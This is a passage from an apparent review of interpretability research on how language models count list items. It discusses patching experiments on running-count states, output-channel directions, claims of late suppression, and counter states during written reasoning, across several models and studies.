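| muse-glimmer-30b | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In three models, the answer partly follows the shifted states. The evidence is clearest in gpt-oss-120b and at layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b, where both controls are close to zero. Shifts about a quarter of the way through the layers had no effect in any model, presumably because later layers could still work out the count from the tokens. Shifts after the answer had formed at the final token also had no effect, for the same reason that late patches to an operand fail in the toy adder. The other three models may use the count at a layer that Dai and Fan didn't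 test, since they tried only four per model.

This patch is much broader than clamping the single direction at the final token. The shifted part contains 64% to 99.9% of the variance across the items' states and may include each item's position in the list as well as the running count.

### Transplanting the last few items

A second experiment tests whether the model adds new items to a running count. Suppose the base list has 20 items and the donor list has 26. The software replaces the residual vectors of the base's last eight items with those of the donor's last eight, in every layer from layer 8 up, and restores the base's states at all earlier positions. It then adds five new items, which neither run has processed, and prompts the model for the total. A model that continues from the transplanted count should answer 31, while one that counts the items in the prompt should answer 25.

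The patch works by changing the keys and values that the new items read, but copying the donor's keys and values directly had no effect. Dai and Fan explain that the copied keys and values contain the donor's token positions, whereas those recomputed from the transplanted states have the positions of the base list.

They used one set of lists to choose how many items and layers to patch, then tested that choice on other lists. In gpt-oss-20b, patching eight items from layer 8 up gave exactly the predicted total in 10 of 13 cases and was off by at most one in 12. In gemma-4-26b, the patch needed twelve items and was exact in 9 of 20 cases. In gpt-oss-120b, the patch started at layer 5 and was exact in 7 of 18 cases.

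Three controls support the view that the transplanted states carry a count:

- In sham edits, which write the base's own states back, the answer never changed.
- Donors with the same count but different text before the list also left the answer unchanged, in 8 of 8 cases in gpt-oss-20b. A model that was reacting to foreign states or to their original position would probably have changed its answer. In one speech model in *Repetition, Not Length*, by contrast, a donor with the same count disrupted the output as much as one with a different count.
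- States from earlier in the donor list produced the count at that point plus the number of new items. In gemma-4-26b, this happened in 37 of 45 cases.

In gpt-oss-20b, transplanting one, two or four items had no effect, so the last item alone doesn't hold a usable total. Starting the patch at layer 9 or above also failed every time, and the limit was nearly the same in the two models with more layers. New items therefore seem to read the running count at about that depth, while the final token reads from the items at higher layers, where the shifts worked. These sites carry the count, but the experiments don't show which attention heads or MLPs add one for each new item.

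### The same patch on an object history

Dai and Fan applied the same patch to a task without counting. Several named objects start in named places, two lines each describe a swap, and gemma-4-26b has to output an object's final location. The donor prompt differs only in the first swap. The patch replaces the states over the second line, which is identical in both prompts, so any change in the answer must come from information about the first swap that those states carry.

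They had to discard an earlier design, in which the patched line itself described a different swap. That patch moved every affected object to the donor's location, but the model also gave the donor's swap when asked what the line contained, so the patch had in effect replaced the text.

In the final design, the answer matched the donor's arrangement in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the number of objects and the type of donor. After sham edits, it matched in 13% to 39%. The effect was clear with three objects and a changed first swap (81 of 144 questions against 23 of 144) but small in some other conditions (45 of 96 against 37 of 96 in one). In every case, the model could still correctly report the first swap.

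They then took 40 histories in which the patch had moved an object and let the model reason in writing before it answered. One reply was cut off, and in 38 of the other 39 the model put the object in its true place. After the patch, the model could still read the starting places and the first swap in the prompt. It restated the starting arrangement and applied both swaps in order, so it no longer needed the patched summary. Similarly, in the experiments on written steps in Qwen2.5-7B, patches to the question stopped having an effect once the model had repeated the equation.

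According to Dai and Fan, a list of identical items can't be reconstructed this way, because a written "12" can't be tied to the twelfth item. Their evidence is mostly behavioural. Among 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on left the median capacity unchanged. The argument doesn't apply to every model. Reasoning raised the capacity of the two gpt-oss models by 64% and 113%, as they listed the items again with regular subtotals, but lowered gemma-4-26b's by 40%.

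### The numeric output channel

Near the top of the network, the answer lies along the directions in the final token's state that the unembedding matrix uses to score the possible answer tokens. Dai and Fan could identify these directions without fitting anything. In the last layer, patching only these directions gave the donor's answer every time in five of the six models. Patching everything else in the state never did. When they replaced the state's component along these directions with its average, at most 6 of 20 previously correct answers stayed correct, but all 20 stayed correct when they did the same to the count direction.

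The exception was gemma-4-26b. The patch made the donor's digit rank above the base's in all 17 cases, but the model then printed a token that wasn't a digit.

These results are partly guaranteed because the unembedding computes each answer's logit from exactly these directions, so changing them just before the output must change the scores. Dai and Fan therefore repeated the tests on two tasks that need no counting: copying a number from the prompt and looking up the number that belongs to a named key. The channel behaved the same way. The next table shows the first layer at which replacing the final token's whole state transferred at least 80% of the donors' answers.

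| Model | Copying | Looking up | Counting | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 21 | 19 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 | 23 | 20 | 36 |
| gemma-4-26b | 25 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 43 | 39 | 49 | 52 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 36 | 38 | 35 | 40 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 68 | 65 | 68 | 80 |

The depths for counting and copying are close in most models, though not in muse-glimmer-30b, where the gap reaches ten layers. Copying a number requires no calculation, yet the answer still appears at the final token just as late as it does in counting. The output channel is therefore a readout, and its depth is weak evidence of where the model counts.

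In gpt-oss-120b, the count reaches the final token before it enters the output directions. From layer 20 to layer 26, patching in a donor's state transfers its answer almost entirely through other directions. The answer moves into the output directions at layer 27. A patch at layer 22 therefore replaces a count in some internal form, while a patch at layer 30 replaces support for a particular token.

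The final states also behaved like votes for tokens when Dai and Fan moved them gradually from one count to another. The answer switched about halfway, whereas if the states represented a quantity on a scale, it should have passed through the numbers in between. A number more than two away from both ends became the top answer in only one of the 79 pairs for which an intermediate answer was possible. Periodic codes did not explain the output any better. Rotating the circle for the last digit changed at most 6 of 180 answers per model, and never to the number that the rotation predicted.

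### A counter that moves from item to item

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found a similar running count in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3, using lists of one to nine fruits. Their tool, CountScope, patches the state of one item into a short prompt with a single placeholder and a question about how many items there are. When the original list repeated one fruit and the question came first, each item's state led Qwen2.5 to answer with that item's position in the list, such as "3" for the third item. Qwen2.5 gave the matching number a probability of at least 0.94 for the first seven items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth.

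Position in the list can't fully explain this. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the last items of the three groups gave 2, 3 and 4, although their positions are 2, 5 and 9.

To see whether later items use the count, Hasani and colleagues patched the last k items of a donor list over the first k items of a base list. If the remaining items continue from the donor's count, then

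predicted answer = N(donor) + N(base) − k

With five items in the donor list, four in the base list and k = 2, the predicted answer is 7, even though the text contains four items. Patching two items gave the predicted answer an average probability of 0.82 in Qwen2.5 and 0.70 in Llama 3.

Patching one item was much less successful than Hasani and colleagues' score suggests. The score averages the rise in the predicted answer's probability and the fall in the original answer's. Patching one item in Qwen2.5 scored 0.23, but they separately report that the predicted answer had a probability of 0.00, so the patch had only made the original answer less likely. As in Dai and Fan's models, one item wasn't enough to carry the count forward. The effect was also weak when the question came after the list, with scores of 0.10 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5, so knowing the task in advance seems to matter.

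If the last item of a seven-item list receives the state from the end of a four-item list, the model tends to answer 6, the largest count still present. If the donor list is longer, the model tends to give the donor's count. The last item alone therefore doesn't determine the answer. Dai and Fan found a different asymmetry in gemma-4-26b, where transplants were exact only when the donor's count was no larger than the base's, so evidently models don't all combine conflicting counts in the same way.

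The states over commas also carry a count, usually the next item's. Replacing every comma's state with the first comma's lowered performance by 0.75 in lists that repeat one fruit and by 0.97 in mixed lists, and Hasani and colleagues conclude that models use separators as a shortcut. However, this patch gives every comma the first comma's signal, so it is stronger evidence that commas can mislead the model than that the model needs them.

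Other results from Hasani and colleagues suggest that the shortcut matters far more in Llama 3 than in Qwen2.5. When they removed the commas from lists of one fruit, Qwen2.5 still got 97% to 100% right, while Llama 3 fell to between 19% and 25%. In the two-item version of the continued-counting test, patching only the fruits gave the predicted answer a probability of 0.58 in Qwen2.5 and 0.17 in Llama 3. Patching only the commas gave that answer a probability of 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and 0.41 in Llama 3.

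### Does the model suppress a correct count?

If an item's state contains the right count, a wrong answer might come from layers that override it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues this for counting how often a letter appears in a word. The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3, but probes at the word's last token recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt.

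The logit lens suggested that the last two layers favour the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the second-to-last MLP shifted about 4% of the probability away from the correct answer, the final attention heads another 9% and the final MLP 8%. In Llama 3.2-3B, the final MLP accounted for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5%. Patching gave weaker evidence for this, with one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B reducing the recovery of the correct answer by 10% to 15%.

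The evidence for suppression is less direct than it looks. The logit-lens figures come only from prompts that the model got wrong, so the correct answer had to score below another at some point. Each letter also had its own probe, so the probes may have read the word's spelling. A model can represent spelling, which is an input to the count, without having counted anything in response to the question.

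Venkatesh (2026) reports a similar pattern for lists of repeated words in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*. When asked to count ten occurrences of "apple" separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Probes at the final token predicted the right count with an R² of at least 0.93 in every layer after the embeddings, but they were fitted to only 13 lists, in which the count increased with the prompt's length.

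In the smaller model, the logit lens readout changes from 12 to 8 at the layer-14 MLP. If this MLP were simply covering up a correct count, setting its output to zero should reveal that count, but the answer for ten apples remained 8, and the answers for lists of 12 and 15 became 16. In the larger model, replacing the layer-26 MLP's output with an average gave correct answers for lists of 8, 9 and 11, but 11 for a list of ten. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also made the larger model count ten items correctly, but didn't help the smaller one. Late interference is a reasonable explanation for some of the larger model's errors, but the removal experiment doesn't support it in the smaller model.

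For longer lists, Dai and Fan found no exact count for later layers to override. When lists were just beyond a model's capacity, the probe's estimate at the earliest tested layer still rose with the true count, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. No probe gave the exact number in more than 11% of cases. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, found that large counts remain readable in two models of about 30 billion parameters, but that the average states for neighbouring large counts are three to six times closer together than those for small ones. Both results suggest that models lose precision in long lists rather than suppress a precise answer.

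### Counter states in written reasoning

Written reasoning helps more when the items have names. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records about cities through long passages and asked models to count them. Across twelve comparisons, written reasoning improved accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points on average. This fits Dai and Fan's explanation, because a model can write down a city's name and find the record again.

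Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B gathered information from records throughout the passage, using a set of attention heads at the position that predicts the total. Switching these heads off changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4% and 6% for random heads. Here the total seems to depend on many positions, whereas in the fruit lists the last few items carry most of it. Shan and colleagues also tried to shift the count along a fitted direction at the last record, but this did not reliably change the answer.

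When the models wrote out their reasoning, they looked up the records one after another. To find out how the models keep track of their progress, Shan and colleagues used reasoning that listed the cities without numbering them. At a single layer, they copied the states from one listed item into the item before it. For example, when the model has just written the third city, the patch replaces that city's states with those of the fourth. If the model uses those states to track its progress, it should skip the fourth city and write the fifth next.

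Qwen made the skip in 24 of 30 cases and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the patch used the item's own states, Qwen never skipped and Gemma skipped in 2 cases. After a successful skip, Qwen continued correctly from the new place in all 24 cases and Gemma in 20 of 21, without another patch. The states therefore help determine which record the model looks up next.

The states over the fourth item may cause the skip without containing a number, because they also carry information about the fourth city. A model that looks for the record after that city would skip in the same way. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their patch transfers both number and city information. Patching in states from another passage, with different cities listed in the same order, could help separate the two explanations.

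The models relied on the list they had written to give the final total. After the reasoning was complete, setting the states over the original records to zero left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Setting the states over the written list to zero reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. This also helps explain why reasoning undid the patch on the object history but not this one. The object patch changed a summary in the prompt, which the model could rebuild from the text, while this patch changed the state that determines which part of the text the model reads next.
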